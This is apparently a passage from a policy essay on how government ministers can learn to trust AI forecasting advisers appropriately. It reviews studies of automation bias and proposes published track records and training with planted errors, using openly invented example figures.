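In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied what would make senior officials rely on intelligence that came partly from AI. They did the work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for two parts of the British intelligence community. They interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise in January 2024 in which 16 senior officials faced a threat to an election and received the output of a fictional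 AI classifier.

The senior officials examined the AI's findings far more closely than they normally would other intelligence. Only a minority asked for technical details such as how the system had been used before. All the officials were uncomfortable with results nobody could explain, and they wanted other evidence to confirm the findings. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. AI output alone could justify looking further but not a high-stakes action.

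In the case of the seized ship, those instincts would help ministers on some points but not others. Staff can confirm the ship's position from another source. The obvious way to confirm the 80 percent forecast is to check it against a second model, but that model may agree only because it was trained on the same texts. A track record is better evidence for the forecast, and few of the officials asked for one.

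The group also dealt badly with unequal knowledge. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One of them said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues recommend formal accreditation of AI systems, short expert briefings just before important decisions, and plain wording for everyone, with technical detail on request.

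They also suggest that officials may need fewer briefings as they become comfortable with AI. But people become comfortable with anything they use every day, whether or not it is reliable, so comfort alone doesn't justify fewer briefings. In 2024 these officials had little experience of such systems and knew that researchers were watching them, so their successors may be far less suspicious.

A one-page record could give ministers a better basis for trust. Forethought wants developers to publish where their forecasting tools do well and where they do badly, and a ministry could do the same for its own adviser. With invented figures, it might look like this:

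| Kind of question, current version only | Forecasts scored | System's Brier score | Staff's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained fishing boats | 310 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Sanctions and UN votes | 85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Merchant ships seized by a navy | 2 | Too few | Too few |
| Any crisis that lasted less than a day | 0 | None | None |

Reporting only the overall average of 0.13 would hide the last two rows, which matter most for the seized ship. Staff could slowly fill those rows with sealed advice from real crises. Ministers would also have to read the page, and the Sigma games show that accurate warnings can go unused.

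### Experience and over-reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

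If ministers follow the same curve, one afternoon of training might move them from too much suspicion to too much trust. The experiment doesn't show this, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone. Someone who has worked with AI for years may differ from a novice in many other ways. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

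Professionals can also rely too little on algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that US national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's forecasts than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. So a course that only warned ministers about over-reliance could make their decisions worse.

Kahn and two colleagues later compared two real weapons systems, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). They argue that how a service trains its crews and divides work between people and machines affects how far the crews trust automation. In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen, and later inquiries partly blamed crews' excessive trust in the system. But in 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot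 down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, believing it was descending towards them when the ship's own data showed it climbing. General scepticism about automation would not have helped the *Vincennes* crew, so crews need to know when to doubt the machine.

### Does practice teach ministers when to doubt?

Ordinary practice with a good system gives officials few chances to learn how it fails. If the system is right in 95 percent of exercises, a minister who takes part in 20 has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of becoming familiar with it without ever seeing it make a mistake.

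Organisers can plant errors in the advice, but they should count more than the errors that ministers catch, since a minister who rejected everything would catch them all. They also need to count how often ministers reject good advice. These invented figures show the difference:

| | Good advice rejected | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 30% | 50% |
| After practice without planted errors | 10% | 20% |
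| After practice with planted errors | 10% | 60% |

In the middle row, ministers have become familiar with the AI and accept more of all its advice, including the mistakes. In the last row, they have learned to tell good advice from bad. A survey that asked only how confident ministers felt could give the same result in both cases.

Planting errors can also make ministers too distrustful. If half the advice in exercises is faulty, they may reject a sound plan in a real crisis. Organisers should tell them how often the system really fails, and end the course with several exercises in which errors occur at that rate. They should also show ministers each error afterwards and explain what signs of it there were, if any. If the system misjudged a rival, the advice itself may have contained no sign of the error, and ministers should learn to ask the regional specialists.

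Upgrading an AI adviser may invalidate what ministers have learned about it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people play a game in which they chose when to accept a program's advice and learned from the results where it tended to go wrong. When the researchers replaced the program with a more accurate one that made different mistakes, the players could do worse, because they kept trusting it in situations where the old one had been reliable. After an upgrade, a ministry should therefore tell ministers which old weaknesses have gone and which new ones the archive has revealed, and have them practise again before they rely on the adviser.
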